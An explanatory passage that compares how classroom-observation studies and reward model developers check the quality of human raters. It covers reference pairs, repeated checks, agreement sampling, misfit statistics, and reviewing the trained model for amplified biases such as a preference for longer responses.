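Reference items also work well for preference labeling when the developer has a written standard or a known answer, but they need a different design. Tests for classroom observers should include lessons from the whole rating scale, while tests for labelers should include pairs in which superficial features, such as length, favor the wrong response. If the longer response is correct in 16 of 20 reference pairs, a labeler who always picks it will score 80% and pass a 75% cutoff, but if it is correct in only ten, the same labeler will score 50% and fail.

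*PATS* included a few pairs with a clear winner to catch inattentive teachers, but such pairs would rarely reveal a preference for longer responses. If the shorter response is better by 3 points, a labeler who gives the longer one a 1-point bonus will still choose the shorter one 88% of the time.

Labeling projects can also use repeated checks, preferably hidden among ordinary items, as some of the MET project's check videos were. But they need to look for changes in what labelers value, since changes in severity mostly cancel out when a labeler compares two responses. A developer could give labelers the same set of pairs every month and track how often they choose the longer, more cautious or more confident response. Repeating some pairs for the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would also show whether that person's choices are stable.

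Observation projects differ in how many lessons they score twice. In the data behind *Inferring constructs of effective teaching from classroom observations* (2015), two observers scored about 20% of lessons. For *I code or AI code* (2026), a study in Hong Kong, eight observers first scored the same five videos and received individual feedback, then two of them scored each of the remaining 77. When the aim is a fair score for each teacher, a second observer helps on every lesson. A reward model developer can usually collect several labels on a random sample of prompts, enough to measure agreement, and spend the rest of its budget on new prompts. The labelers for that sample should include people who trained separately, because those who learned from the same examples may share a bias.

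Tests of individual labelers need more adjustment, since there is no average score to compare with an expert's. Exam researchers instead use a "misfit" statistic, a measure of how often a judge makes choices that are unlikely given the combined results. If those results give script A a 91% chance of beating script B, choosing B counts as a large surprise and choosing A as a small one. Jones and Davies suggest about ten comparisons for each piece of work, but a chatbot response may appear in only one. A developer could instead train a reward model on everyone else's labels and compare the labeler's choices with its predictions.

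High misfit can mean that a labeler is careless or has a different idea of quality. A blog post from Loughborough University discusses the objection that removing such judges conflicts with relying on expert judgment. A developer should therefore read some of the surprising choices and ask the labeler about them before discarding any labels.

Labeling projects also need a check on the trained model, a step with no real counterpart in classroom observation. Training can magnify a bias that was hard to see in the labels, so the developer should have people examine the new model's responses for changes in length, tone and accuracy. Some of these people should not have supplied training labels, because those who did may like the faults their labels introduced.
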